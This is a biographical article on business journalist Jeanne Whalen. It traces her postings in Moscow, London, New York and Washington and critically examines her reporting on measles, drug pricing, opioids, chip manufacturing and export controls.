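# Jeanne Whalen: her career at the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post

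## Who is Jeanne Whalen, and how did her career begin?

Jeanne Whalen is an American business journalist who covers the US economy for The Wall Street Journal. She first worked there from 1999 to 2018, in Moscow, then London, then New York. She left for The Washington Post, where she was global business reporter, and was back at the Journal by August 2025.

A beat is the subject or industry that a reporter covers, and a byline is the line naming a story's author or authors. A story counts as Whalen's if its byline names her, since newspapers often assign several people to one story and other websites sometimes reprint stories without the names.

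Most of the dates in Whalen's career come from two announcements by her editors. Stefanie Ilgenfritz, who ran the Journal's health and science team, wrote the first to her staff when Whalen moved from London to New York, and Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism, published it. David Cho and Zach Goldfarb, two editors at the Post, wrote the second when they hired her. Roush (2018) published their text on 29 June in *WSJ’s Whalen to join Washington Post biz news desk*.

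| From | Employer | Job and beat |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The Journal, Moscow | Reporter: politics, the economy, oil and gas |
| 2004 | The Journal, London | Reporter: drug makers and health care |
| Between late July 2013 and the end of 2014 | The Journal, New York | Deputy on the health and science team |
| 9 July 2018 | The Post | Global business reporter |
| By August 2025 | The Journal | Economics reporter |

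Editors write such announcements to praise, so they are weak evidence of the quality of Whalen's work. Cho and Goldfarb called her "ideally suited" to the job and her opioid stories "revelatory", and Ilgenfritz listed her "recent hits". The dates and job titles are more reliable, because an editor has little to gain by getting them wrong and colleagues would notice. The two accounts also agree, though they come from rival newspapers and were written several years apart. Ilgenfritz has Whalen in Moscow from 1999 and in London from 2004, and the Post's editors gave her five years in Moscow and nearly ten in London. Her starting date at the Post was still a plan when they announced it, but *Jeanne Whalen*, a profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, confirms the year and gives her time at the Journal as 19 years, which matches 1999 to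 2018.

Profiles like this one are much less useful for establishing her current job. As late as August 2026, ITIF still listed her at the Post, at least a year after she had returned to the Journal. The only event on her profile is an April 2023 conference, so somebody probably wrote it for that occasion and never updated it. Prowly's *Jeanne Whalen*, an entry in a database of journalists' contact details, had the same mistake in December 2025. KCRW's *Jeanne Whalen*, from a public radio station in California, was even more out of date. In April 2024 it still listed her as the Journal's deputy health and science bureau chief, a job she had left nearly six years earlier. Her return to the Journal has since made the employer correct again, but the title is still wrong.

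### Education and early work

Whalen graduated from Cornell University. Both sets of editors mention the degree but not its subject or year. According to the Post's announcement, she has also written for the Moscow Times, an English-language newspaper, the Financial Times, and Advertising Age, a trade magazine. The editors give no dates for this work, and "has written for" could mean anything from a staff job to a single freelance article. Some of it may well predate 1999, judging by how the Post counted her years abroad.

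### Moscow, 1999 to 2004

Whalen joined the Journal in Moscow the year after the Russian government defaulted on its debt. The Post's editors said she covered politics, the economy and the oil and gas industry there. Ilgenfritz said her coverage ranged from oil and the oligarchs (the businessmen who came to own much of Russia's privatised industry) to "Moscow's secret drag-racing society".

The drag-racing story survives because a reader pasted it into an internet forum for car owners, with the date 9 December 2002. For *Meet the Leader of the Pack*, Whalen spent a night with Katya Karenina, a 21-year-old manicurist who had renamed herself after Tolstoy's heroine and ran an illegal racing league. The drivers met in a car park in central Moscow. Just before midnight, nearly 200 cars followed Karenina's red Volkswagen past the Kremlin and out to a country road, where more than a thousand spectators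 had gathered. Entry cost $18. The cars raced in pairs over a quarter of a mile, at more than 120 miles an hour, and the night's winners each got about $400. Karenina beat a Volga, the old car of the Soviet elite, in her first race and eventually lost to an Audi.

The article is a colour piece with some economics in it. Whalen attributed the craze to young Russians having money to spend for the first time, and compared them with the American teenagers who took up drag racing in the boom after the Second World War. The children of the new rich brought Mercedes and BMWs, while a 22-year-old with a boxy Lada had spent $1,000 on the engine and doubled its horsepower. The police had chased the racers out of the city centre and had recently threatened to clear the car park with a fire hose. Drivers hinted that bribes had kept the police away, and Whalen reported this only as a hint. She was just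 as careful to attribute to the organisers the claim that the league had never had a serious crash, and she followed it by describing drunk spectators who had stumbled onto the track.

One night at the races is weak evidence of how she covered an oil company or an election. The evidence for that part of her Moscow reporting is what her editors said about it.

### London, 2004 to about 2013

In London, Whalen covered the European pharmaceutical industry and, Ilgenfritz added, "the occasional royal wedding". The London stories Ilgenfritz picked out all concern public health and are easier to check than the Moscow ones.

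The first, *As Hepatitis C Spreads, Scotland Steps In*, appeared in The Wall Street Journal on 16 May 2013 under Whalen's name alone. Hepatitis C is a virus that spreads through blood, often through shared needles, and can take 20 years or more to seriously damage the liver. Few countries offered treatment to people who inject drugs. Doctors considered them unlikely to keep appointments or finish a months-long course, and the medicine cost between $10,000 and $40,000 a patient. Scotland had set aside £100 million for 2008 to 2015 to find and treat infections regardless of the patient's history. Some regions, including Dundee, were even treating people who still used heroin.

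The argument for treating active users was that curing them would also protect the people who would have shared their needles. Current and former injecting drug users made up about 90% of Scottish infections. Whalen cited research from the University of Bristol, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and other institutions, which suggested that treating 20 in every 1,000 active users each year could cut the prevalence of the virus by nearly 30% in a decade. The programme's early results also looked good. It was treating about 1,100 new patients a year, nearly three times as many as in 2007, and doctors had diagnosed about half of the 38,000 Scots with chronic infections, up from 39%.

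It is less clear whether active users do as well on the treatment. Whalen cited a University of Dundee study of 291 patients, in which treatment cured 61% of those who had never injected drugs, 55% of former users and 47% of active ones. The researchers concluded that active drug use was no barrier to a cure. That is fair, since nearly half of the active users were cured, but the 14-point gap between them and patients who had never injected still matters. Whalen also met a 44-year-old man who had been treated successfully and then reinfected himself, the outcome other countries feared they would be paying for. She quoted Brian Edlin, a New York doctor whose own study of active users had a cure rate of 72%, as saying that other doctors' doubts were legitimate and needed more research. Much of the story, though, follows Brian Stephens, a Dundee nurse who gave patients his mobile number and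 sometimes waited for hours at needle exchanges for people who never came.

*Wall Street Journal Investigates Shipments Of Fake Malaria Medicines*, a news digest item from the American health-policy organisation KFF, summarises an investigation that Whalen wrote with two Journal colleagues. They looked at Chinese counterfeits of Coartem, a malaria drug made by the Swiss company Novartis, on sale in the markets of Luanda, the capital of Angola. The year before, a shipping container of stereo speakers had turned out to hold 1.4 million packets of fake Coartem, the largest seizure of counterfeit medicine on record. Novartis responded that it was working with governments and police and had added security features to its packaging. The digest item is dated 29 May without a year, but the year is probably 2013, because Ilgenfritz grouped the investigation with stories from May and July 2013. How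 the three reporters divided the work is unknown.

Ilgenfritz also mentioned fake cancer drugs. A Journal story on that subject is still available as a Fox News reprint, *How fake cancer drugs entered the US*, but the reprint has no byline, so it cannot be attributed to Whalen. It does illustrate the trade she was covering. A Canadian internet pharmacy had built its business selling Americans medicine at Canada's controlled prices. By 2003 the big drug makers had cut off its Canadian supply, and it began buying in countries with looser regulation. In late 2011, the Journal reported, companies in the same group sold American doctors two batches of fake Avastin, a cancer drug. A lawyer for the group said the pharmacy's website was separate from the companies that had handled the fakes.

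The best known of Whalen's London stories, *Fifteen Years After Autism Panic, a Plague of Measles Erupts* (Whalen and McKay, 2013), made the front page. Whalen and Betsy McKay, a colleague at the Journal, went to Port Talbot, in southwest Wales, after a measles outbreak that had infected 1,219 people since the previous November. They traced it back to 1998, when Andrew Wakefield, a doctor in London, published a paper on 12 children suggesting that the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Later research found no such link, and the medical journal retracted the paper in 2010. Many Welsh parents had long since refused the vaccine by then, and the outbreak fell hardest on their children, who were between 10 and 18 when it happened.

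Vaccination had dropped all over Britain, but this corner of Wales fared especially badly, which the reporters attributed largely to another newspaper, the South Wales Evening Post. In 1997 the paper printed one mother's fears about the vaccine and told parents who wanted to join her campaign to call its news desk. Dozens of stories about worried parents followed. By the third quarter of 1998, uptake among two-year-olds had fallen by 14% in the area where the paper circulated, compared with 2.4% in the rest of Wales. Health experts there told the reporters that the coverage was probably the main reason. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but they don't show how much of the fall was due to the articles and how much to the parents' group, which had found its members through the paper.

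Another comparison in the story makes the outbreak look slightly more unusual than it was. Whalen and McKay compare the 1,219 infections with 105 in all of Wales in 2011, which was a quiet year. Further down, they report 567 cases for 2009, still less than half the outbreak's total. Wakefield denied any part in causing the outbreak and blamed the government for not offering a vaccine against measles alone. An epidemiologist at Public Health Wales replied that Britain had not approved one at the time. The Evening Post's editor had already defended its coverage as "full and responsible".

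KFF summarised the story for health-policy readers, along with a response in Forbes by Emily Willingham. Willingham acknowledged that others had made the story's main point many times, that measles does not stay in poor countries, but thought it was worth repeating.

### The move to New York, and two years unaccounted for

Ilgenfritz's announcement is dated only "Monday", but it was probably written in the second half of 2013. She mentioned the measles story, which appeared on Friday 19 July 2013, so she cannot have written before 22 July. Whalen had arrived in London in 2004, and the Post's editors counted "nearly 10 years" in the bureau there, so she must have left by the end of 2014. The second half of 2013 is most likely because the stories Ilgenfritz called recent, when they can be dated, all come from May and July of that year. In New York, Whalen became a deputy to Ilgenfritz alongside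 Ron Winslow. During these years she worked on the drug-pricing series that was a Pulitzer finalist in 2016.

Cho and Goldfarb wrote that Whalen had spent 17 years reporting overseas, but the same dates account for fewer. Five years in Moscow and nearly ten in London make a little under 15. Even if she stayed in London into 2014, and every calendar year from 1999 onwards counts as a full one, the total is 16.

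Work abroad before she joined the Journal would explain the discrepancy. The Post's editors attributed the five years and the ten to the Journal's bureaux, but they did not link the 17 to any employer. If Whalen was abroad continuously until she left London, the 17 years began in 1996 or 1997. The Moscow Times is the obvious candidate for the first of those years, since working there would have put her in the city where, in Ilgenfritz's words, she "joined the Journal". The Financial Times is also possible, or the Post may have miscounted. A Moscow Times byline from 1997 or 1998 would largely settle the question.

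## What did her reporting on drug prices and opioids show?

Whalen's most substantial story on drug prices appeared on 1 December 2015. She compared US prices for branded drugs with those in Norway, England and the Canadian province of Ontario. Branded drugs are sold under a company's own brand name, usually while a patent keeps cheaper copies off the market. US prices were higher for 93% of the 40 drugs she could compare with Norway, 98% of the 40 she could compare with England and 93% of the 30 she could compare with Ontario. The full text is on the Pulitzer Prizes website, with the rest of the Journal series it belonged to.

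### How the comparison worked

American drug prices are hard to find out because insurers negotiate confidential rebates and often nobody pays the list price. Whalen instead used the public prices from Medicare Part B, the part of US public health insurance that pays for drugs given mainly in doctors' offices. Drug companies report the average price at which they sell each medicine to doctors' offices and distributors, and Medicare sets its payment at that average plus 6%. Patients are responsible for 20% of the cost.

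The Journal began with the drugs for which Part B paid medical practices the most in 2013, the latest year with data. It removed any that had generic competition in 2015 and any without a foreign price. It then compared what each health system paid for the remaining drugs in the third quarter of 2015. Some of the foreign prices came from nonpublic data.

The percentages imply that all but three of the drugs were cheaper in Norway, all but one in England and all but two in Ontario. They don't show how much cheaper, but the individual prices in the series suggest that the differences varied a lot.

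| Drug | Main use | Price abroad | Medicare's price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolia | Osteoporosis | $260 (Norway) | $893 | 71% |
| Rituxan | Cancer | $1,527 (Norway) | $3,678 | 58% |
| Lucentis | Eye disease | $894 (Norway) | $1,936 | 54% |
| Cimzia, two syringes | Rheumatoid arthritis | $1,117 (England) | $2,357 | 53% |
| Perjeta | Breast cancer | $3,579 at most (Norway) | $4,222 | At least 15% |

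Norway makes a good comparison because it is rich and expensive. Its output per person was $97,000 in 2014, compared with $55,000 in the US, and a Big Mac there cost $5.65. Drug companies cut some prices for poor countries, but that cannot explain a discount for Norway.

### Why Norway paid less

Norway's state health system pays for most prescription drugs, so a company has a strong reason to reach a deal with it. The government first sets a maximum price, which is the average of the three lowest prices among nine neighbouring countries. The company must then request a price at or below that maximum and compare the drug's costs and benefits in detail with those of existing treatments. Norway recommends giving the result as a cost per quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines how long patients live with how healthy they are. If the Norwegian Medicines Agency decides the drug is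 not worth the money, the company can bring better evidence or lower its price.

Prolia went through this process when Amgen and GlaxoSmithKline asked Norway to cover the injection for certain women with osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. The agency concluded that it was not cost-effective compared with Aclasta, an older infusion that protects against fractures for longer after treatment stops. The companies lowered the price, and Norway agreed to cover Prolia for women aged 75 or over, for whom it seemed to work somewhat better. A syringe then cost Norway $260, while Medicare, which had no age requirement, paid $893. The 6% that Medicare adds may explain part of the difference, but without it the American price would still be about $842, more than three times Norway's.

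Kristin Svanqvist, the agency's head of reimbursement, told Whalen that the threat of refusal was often enough to get a discount. It did not get one for Tresiba, an insulin from Novo Nordisk. The company said the drug caused fewer drops in blood sugar at night, but Svanqvist called the documentation "quite lousy" and did not think the benefit justified a 70% higher price. Novo Nordisk stood by the drug and said Norway had never asked for a lower price. Norway also turned down Perjeta, a breast-cancer drug from Roche, and patients and doctors protested on television. Roche eventually offered a discount on condition that the terms stayed secret.

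England has its own body for judging cost-effectiveness and caps the health service's yearly spending on drugs. The industry has to pay back anything above the cap. Canada has no single large buyer, but a federal board sets a maximum price for each new patented drug, based partly on prices in seven other countries. The company cannot then raise the price faster than inflation. Ontario's low prices therefore suggest that regulation can do much to keep drug prices down even where buyers are divided.

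In 2015 the law barred Medicare from negotiating drug prices and from using the cost per quality-adjusted life year as a threshold for coverage. Gail Wilensky, who had run Medicare in the 1990s, told Whalen that Medicare would cover any approved drug that a licensed doctor prescribed. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 partly lifted the ban on negotiation. Medicare can now negotiate prices for a limited number of the drugs it spends most on, once they have been on the market for years and have no generic competition. The first ten negotiated prices took effect in January 2026, all for drugs under its pharmacy benefit. Negotiated prices for Part B drugs, the kind Whalen compared, begin in 2028.

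### Research spending and the limits of the method

Drug companies responded that price controls discourage research and deny patients some drugs. Richard Evans, an analyst who had once worked on pricing at Roche, told Whalen that most large drug companies made the majority of their profits in the US and would almost certainly cut research if American prices fell to European levels. Whalen pointed out that high prices also paid for marketing, including the consumer advertising that Europe bans. Drug and biotechnology companies in a broad US share index had an average net profit margin of 16%, compared with about 7% for all companies in the index.

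Those margins suggest that companies could lose some revenue without cutting research, though they might still choose to cut it. Evans's prediction is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many fewer new drugs there would be if prices were cut. Norway's decisions support the industry's other complaint, about access. Norway covered Prolia only for older women and did not cover Tresiba at all, so its prices were low partly because it was willing to limit or refuse coverage.

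The comparison covers only one class of drugs, and its results may not hold for medicines that patients buy at a pharmacy. Joseph Walker, one of Whalen's colleagues on the series, reported that Eli Lilly had doubled the list price of its insulin Humalog over five years, while the company said its price after rebates had risen only 3%. Comparing list prices would have been badly misleading for Humalog.

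Confidential discounts also make foreign prices uncertain. Norway paid less for Perjeta than the published maximum, and England's health service described its published prices as "indicative". Medicare's figures start from the average amount companies received, so hidden foreign discounts would make the real gap larger than the one Whalen reported. The choice of drugs may have exaggerated the gap, because starting with those that cost Medicare the most probably favoured drugs with unusually high American prices. Neither problem is likely to reverse a result with so few exceptions, but both make it risky to generalise about the size of the gap.

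### The series and the pharmacy stories

The series was a finalist for the 2016 Pulitzer Prize in Explanatory Reporting. Five reporters wrote its eight stories, and Whalen's byline is on three. Jonathan Rockoff and Ed Silverman wrote the first story, about a Canadian company, Valeant, that bought two heart drugs and raised their list prices by 525% and 212% the same day. Walker found that US revenue from 30 top-selling pharmacy drugs had grown three times as fast as prescriptions, and he also wrote about insured patients who could not afford their medicine. Peter Loftus reported on the University of Minnesota's efforts to control its drug bill. Rockoff described how Pfizer settled on $9,850 a month for a cancer drug, a price that had little to do with the cost of research. That does not refute the industry's argument, since a company can charge as much as buyers will pay and still spend some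 of the money on research.

Whalen's other two stories, both with Rockoff, appeared on 26 and 29 October 2015. They examined Philidor, a mail-order pharmacy that helped Valeant sell expensive drugs when insurers objected to the price. Three former Philidor employees said that Valeant staff had worked in its offices and used false names in emails, including "Peter Parker", to hide the connection between the companies. Philidor denied trying to hide the connection. It said that colleagues knew who these people were and that the separate email names kept the two companies' confidential information apart.

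The second article had stronger evidence because the reporters had seen Philidor's training documents. If an insurer had no contract with Philidor, staff were to resubmit the claim under another pharmacy's identification number. If the insurer rejected a drug over its cost, they were to lower the price by $500 at a time until the claim went through, then raise it in $100 steps to get as close as possible to the most the insurer would pay. Philidor said it was trying to get patients their prescribed drugs at the lowest possible cost to them.

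Gerard Baker, then the Journal's editor in chief, told the Pulitzer judges that Valeant had since cut its ties with Philidor. The Journal can take only part of the credit. A hedge fund betting against Valeant's shares had accused the company of using the pharmacies to inflate revenue the week before the first article, and ProPublica had already reported on documents from California's pharmacy regulator. In his letter, Baker also mistakenly wrote that Walker's figures for the 30 drugs covered a decade, when they covered five years.

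### Opioids

In 2016 Whalen worked on *Hooked*, a Journal series about opioid addiction. Much of it concerned fentanyl, a synthetic opioid up to 50 times as potent as heroin. Fentanyl is used legally as a painkiller and anaesthetic, but illicit versions were driving a surge in deaths. Synthetic opioids were involved in 19,413 of the 42,249 opioid deaths in the US that year, overtaking prescription opioids, according to California Healthline's *Overdoses Involving Fentanyl Surpasses Deaths From Prescription Opioids*.

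*The Chinese Connection Fueling America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Whalen and Spegele, 2016) described a supply network that began in China. Some Chinese companies exported fentanyl illegally. Others sold chemical variants that China had not yet banned, or fentanyl ingredients and pill presses, which China did not regulate. Chinese shippers often mislabelled the presses. One 235-kilogram press arrived at Los Angeles airport labelled as a "hole puncher".

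The reporters followed the fentanyl ingredient NPP to a Mexican laboratory that investigators had linked to a fentanyl crisis in Chicago in 2006. One of the laboratory's operators told US investigators that he had bought the NPP from Kinbester, a trading company in the Chinese port of Xiamen. They found an email offering 30 kilograms at $250 a kilogram. Kinbester's owner told the Journal that the company had sold 10 kilograms to a Mexican buyer and never asked clients why they wanted a product. The US later began regulating NPP, but selling it was still legal in China when the story appeared, and no United Nations convention controlled it. Several chemists and US officials knew of no use for it except making fentanyl.

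This is the best-supported part of the story, because the buyer and the seller both described a sale. The broader claim, that China was the "primary source" of fentanyl and its ingredients, came from an internal briefing by the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Whalen and Spegele did not give a figure for China's share. They also reported the Chinese side. Liu Yuejin, a senior narcotics official, had told a UN meeting that countries where people use the drugs must also deal with demand. A supplier of pill presses compared himself to a knife factory that cannot be blamed for a murder.

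That October, Whalen reported that the US had asked the UN to control two fentanyl ingredients, according to KFF Health News' *With New Drug To Help Addicts, Pharma Companies Chase Profits From Opioid*. There is no evidence that the Journal's story prompted the request. The trade in ingredients has remained important, and Reuters (2025) described China as the supplier of raw materials and Mexico as the main manufacturer. In 2016 Whalen and Spegele had reported on Mexican laboratories and finished fentanyl from China.

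Whalen's other known story in the series, *The Children of the Opioid Crisis*, appeared on 15 December 2016. KFF Health News' *The Most Vulnerable Victims Of The Opioid Epidemic* (2016) credits the story to her alone. The Wall Street Journal's *How the opioid crisis is impacting American children* (2016), a shortened version on the Fox News website, begins with two Ohio boys, aged 3 and 2, whom a police officer found in a filthy apartment with no food. Three years later, when the boys were already living with their grandparents, their mother died of an overdose at 24.

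Whalen used state figures to show that the family was part of a wider problem. Hot Air's *The children of the opioid crisis* (2016) reproduces some of them. The number of children removed from their parents had risen by 19% in Ohio since 2010, with opioids the main cause, and by 40% in Vermont between 2013 and 2016. In West Virginia, the number in foster care grew by 24% between 2012 and 2016. These figures cover different periods and do not all count the same thing, so they can't be used to rank the states. They also don't show exactly how much of each increase was due to opioids.

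Colleagues wrote at least three of the other stories. Jon Kamp and Arian Campo-Flores wrote about one family's experience of fentanyl (KFF Health News, *Fentanyl Nightmare Holds Family In Grips*, 2016) and about a couple accused of making pills at home (KFF Health News, *When A Tragedy Saves A Life*). Walker wrote about Insys, which made a prescription fentanyl painkiller (KFF Health News, *Pharma Billionaire's Tactics Come Under Scrutiny As Opioid Crisis Rages On*, 2016).

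### Awards

*Three months, 700 steps* (Cortez, 2021), a Spanish summary of one of Whalen's later articles, includes a biographical note listing four of her honours. The organisations that gave them confirm all four. Only the 2017 print award from the National Institute for Health Care Management (NIHCM) was in doubt, because NIHCM Foundation's online list has *Hooked* as a finalist. But the foundation's announcement from the time, *Winners Named in 23rd Annual NIHCM Research and Journalism Awards* (2017), names *Hooked* as the winner for general-circulation print journalism.

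The Association of Health Care Journalists' *2015 winners named in top health journalism contest* (2016) lists the drug-pricing series as first in the business category. *2015 Award Winners*, from Investigative Reporters and Editors, lists another honour for the series. The Newswomen's Club of New York's *2017 Front Page Award Recipients* (2017) lists Whalen's award for her opioid reporting.

| Organisation | Result | Work | Reporters named |
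|---|---|---|---|
| The Pulitzer Prizes | Finalist, 2016 | Drug-pricing series | Whalen and four colleagues |
| Association of Health Care Journalists | First place, 2015 awards | Drug-pricing series | Whalen, Rockoff and Walker |
| IRE | Finalist, 2015 awards | Drug-pricing series | Whalen and four colleagues |
| NIHCM Foundation | Winner, 2017 | *Hooked* | Whalen and seven colleagues |
| The Newswomen's Club of New York | Winner, in-depth newspaper reporting, 2017 | Opioid reporting | Whalen alone |

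The Newswomen's Club award is the clearest recognition of Whalen's own work. The club honours only women, and she was the only reporter it named, although Valerie Bauerlein and Jennifer Levitz also worked on *Hooked*.

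## What did she report on trade, computer chips and export controls at the Washington Post?

The Post created a new job for Whalen in 2018. In the announcement that Roush published, her editors said she would travel widely and report on "profound changes in the world economy" as the US upended its trade relationships. She started on 9 July, three days after the first tariffs of the US trade war with China took effect.

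Whalen's earliest confirmed stories on the trade dispute date from the summer of 2020, when much of the dispute concerned computer chips. No tariff story from 2018 or 2019 is confirmed to carry her byline.

### Huawei and the Republican turn to subsidies

On 17 August 2020, Whalen and Nakashima (2020), in *U.S. tightens restrictions on Huawei yet again*, reported the Trump administration's "harshest step yet" to keep chips from Huawei, a Chinese maker of smartphones and telecoms equipment. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods and technology to named countries or companies, or require a licence for it. The US had banned exports of American technology to Huawei in May 2019, calling it a security threat, according to GigaLaw's *U.S. Takes New Steps to Block Huawei's Access to Semiconductor Chips*. But Huawei could still buy chips made outside the US. In May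 2020 the Commerce Department restricted those made to Huawei's own designs, and the August rule extended the restriction to chips on general sale. The department also added 38 Huawei affiliates in 21 countries to its blacklist, according to Fortune's *U.S. Puts New Curbs on Access by China's Huawei to U.S. Technology* (2020).

The US restricted chip sales to Huawei with the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make using American software or machinery. Nearly every chip factory in the world uses one or the other, so even a Taiwanese company needed permission from the US government to supply Huawei.

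The August story's headline stressed "the difficulty of closing trade routes". This fairly described the previous 15 months, but the new rule worked much better. In a later Post story, which Stars and Stripes (2022) reprinted without a byline, analysts said the rule had contributed to a 30% fall in Huawei's revenue in 2021, its first annual decline. Huawei had also dropped from first to tenth place in world smartphone sales.

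That summer Whalen also reported on Republicans who wanted to compete with China by subsidising American industry. Nearly every Republican senator had voted for a measure to direct billions of dollars to chip manufacturers. ITIF's extract from her story, *To Counter China, Some Republicans Are Abandoning Free-Market Orthodoxy* (2020), is dated 27 September, but the story itself probably appeared in August, because Whalen wrote that the Senate had voted "last month" and the vote was on 21 July.

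Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, told her that no Republican would have supported such a measure a decade earlier: "Not in a million years." Oren Cass, an adviser to Senator Marco Rubio, argued that research and development eventually follow manufacturing abroad, because the people who make things often have the best ideas for new products. He also wanted the law to require some businesses to buy American technology. He said that making telecoms companies buy domestic equipment for their 5G networks would help US manufacturers and hurt Huawei. Cass and other conservatives cited Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, who had favoured tariffs and subsidies to build up manufacturing.

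Cass had recently founded a think tank, American Compass, which recommended Whalen's story to its readers and noted that she had cited one of its reports. He and Atkinson both promoted industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries, so their approval is weak evidence that the subsidies would work. Atkinson was more sceptical about what Republicans had achieved, saying President Trump's speeches about manufacturing had not led to "any real spending". The chip measure became law in January 2021, but Congress did not fund it until August 2022.

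Hamilton came up again in April 2023, when ITIF held a conference called "Reviving America's Hamiltonian Tradition to Win the Economic Competition With China". ITIF lists the event on Whalen's profile but does not give her role. Journalists often chair panels at think-tank conferences, so the listing is no reason to think she shared the organisers' aims.

### Inside the Malta chip factory

Whalen's most detailed story about chips was *Three months, 700 steps*, the article that Cortez summarised. It appeared on 7 July 2021, during a worldwide shortage that had forced carmakers to halt production. Whalen visited a fab, or chip factory, in Malta, in upstate New York. Its owner, GlobalFoundries, was one of fewer than two dozen companies in the world that made chips in large quantities. She followed the manufacturing process and showed why these companies could not quickly make more.

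Chips start as a wafer, a mirror-smooth disc of silicon 12 inches across. Pods carry the wafers, 25 at a time, along ceiling tracks from one machine to the next. For each layer of the chip, a machine first coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the same tiny pattern repeatedly across the surface. Whalen compared this to stamping every square of a checkerboard, where each square is a future chip. Next, an etching machine engraves the patterns into the wafer, and other machines deposit more chemicals and bake them on. The wafer then goes through the process again with a different pattern.

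Dozens of these layers form billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that control electric currents. Copper wires connect the layers and carry power and signals through the chip. The finished wafer is then ready for cutting. Christopher Belfi, who managed the automated transport system, compared the result to a cake with 60 to 75 layers.

The process takes about 700 steps over three months, or roughly one step every three hours, day and night. The Malta plant produced 500,000 wafers a year, so about 125,000 must have been in progress at any one time, enough to fill 5,000 pods.

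Even a speck of dust can ruin a wafer, so workers wore hoods, jumpsuits, two pairs of gloves and two layers of shoe covers. Belfi had learned to recognise his 95 staff by the way they walked. The lighting was yellow to protect the light-sensitive coating.

The plant contained $10 billion worth of machinery. Its 20 lithography machines cost roughly $100 million each, about a fifth of the total. Fabs typically run such expensive equipment about 90% of the time and stop it only for maintenance and repairs. Eliminating all of that downtime would raise a fab's output by only about 11%. Forecasters expected global chip sales to grow by 20% in 2021 and another 9% in 2022. Sales figures also reflect prices, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that existing factories could not have met the demand just by running for longer. They could also increase output by reducing the number of faulty chips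 on each wafer, as the plant's general manager, Peter Benyon, pointed out.

Benyon also said that one of the lithography machines broke down in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic kept its Dutch manufacturer, ASML, from sending an engineer as it normally would. Instead, a technician at the plant wore an augmented-reality headset so that ASML's engineers in the Netherlands could see inside the machine and oversee the repair.

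Making many more chips required new factories, known as fabs. SEMI, an industry association, expected companies to start building 29 by the end of 2022, including eight each in China and Taiwan and six in the US. Fabs take years to build and equip, so these could do little to help the carmakers who were short of chips in 2021.

They would not have removed every bottleneck, either. That September, the Post reported that coronavirus outbreaks in Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines were delaying production at the factories that cut and package chips. Slashdot's *The Semiconductor Shortage is Getting Worse* quotes the story without a byline, so Whalen may not have written it.

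### The case for subsidies

The US made more than a third of the world's chips in the early 1990s. By 2021 its share was about 13%, while Asia's was about three-quarters. Taiwan alone made 20% of all chips and more than 90% of the most advanced ones, according to a report commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association. Whalen attributed the shift to cheaper labour and heavy subsidies in Asia. Glenn O'Donnell, a technology analyst, also blamed American investors, who had pushed companies to design chips and leave the costly manufacturing to others.

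In June 2021 the Senate approved $52 billion for new factories and chip research. Supporters argued that relying on Asia for chips undermined national security because weapons increasingly depended on them. GlobalFoundries said it would raise output at its Malta factory by at least a quarter if it received some of the money. Intel had pledged $20 billion for two factories in Arizona, and its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, wanted the US share of world production back above 30%.

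Whalen gave the objections much less space. Steven Vogel, a political economist at the University of California, Berkeley, said Taiwanese and South Korean companies were the best in the world on price and quality. He saw "huge efficiency benefits" in a global supply chain, though he thought the US should rebuild some of its manufacturing. Whalen quoted no outright opponent of the subsidies, and several of her sources represented companies that stood to receive them.

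It is debatable how much the companies would have built without subsidies. Intel had announced its Arizona factories before Congress provided any money, and some of GlobalFoundries' customers were ready to help pay for an expansion in return for a secure supply. It is also debatable how far subsidies would make the industry American. Whalen reported that Abu Dhabi's government owned GlobalFoundries, and that Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung would probably be eligible for the money too.

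Hiring was another obstacle. Belfi told her that few colleges taught semiconductor manufacturing. He had been waiting tables at a lakeside resort when he met two of the factory's managers, and his team included former car and Air Force mechanics. GlobalFoundries offered two-year apprenticeships to people without a degree.

### Intel and Arizona

The subsidies became law in August 2022 as the CHIPS and Science Act. Prowly's list of Whalen's articles includes two from 2024 about the results. One reported an $8.5 billion award to Intel, the largest under the act at that point, for factories in Arizona, Ohio, New Mexico and Oregon. The other, *Welcome to Silicon Desert*, was about Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. According to the Post's summary, the promise of CHIPS Act funding had "sparked some of the biggest investments in the nation's history" and transformed the county.

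The act probably explains only part of the boom. Intel pledged $20 billion in March 2021, almost a year and a half before the act passed, although the company may have been counting on subsidies by then. In another Arizona story, Whalen reported that steep rent increases at mobile-home parks were souring voters' views of the economy even as the state prospered.

The $8.5 billion Intel award she reported was preliminary, and the government reduced it to $7.86 billion in the final agreement of November 2024. In August 2025, with about $5.7 billion still unpaid, the Trump administration agreed to take a roughly 10% stake in Intel in exchange for that money and $3.2 billion from a separate programme for defence chips.

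### Export controls on Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US used the foreign direct product rule against a whole country for the first time. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said the restrictions mainly targeted Russia's defence, aerospace and maritime industries. About three dozen other countries adopted similar restrictions.

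In May 2022, Whalen reported on the effects of sanctions on Russia in *Sanctions forcing Russia to use appliance parts in military gear, U.S. says*. A copy on an internet forum has no byline, but Low (2022), in *Sanctions Force Russia To Use Kitchen Appliance Parts For Military Gear*, credits the story to her. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had told a Senate hearing that captured Russian equipment was "filled with semiconductors that they took out of dishwashers and refrigerators". Whalen had worked in Moscow and spoke Russian, but her main sources for this story were American officials.

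Raimondo's claim was second-hand, and she was describing the success of controls that her own department ran. When Whalen asked where the claim came from, Robyn Patterson, a department spokeswoman, told her that Ukrainian officials had opened captured tanks and found parts from refrigerators and from commercial and industrial machinery. The parts "appear to make up for other unavailable components", Patterson said. Patterson's account is more cautious than Raimondo's and includes industrial machinery, a less surprising source of tank parts.

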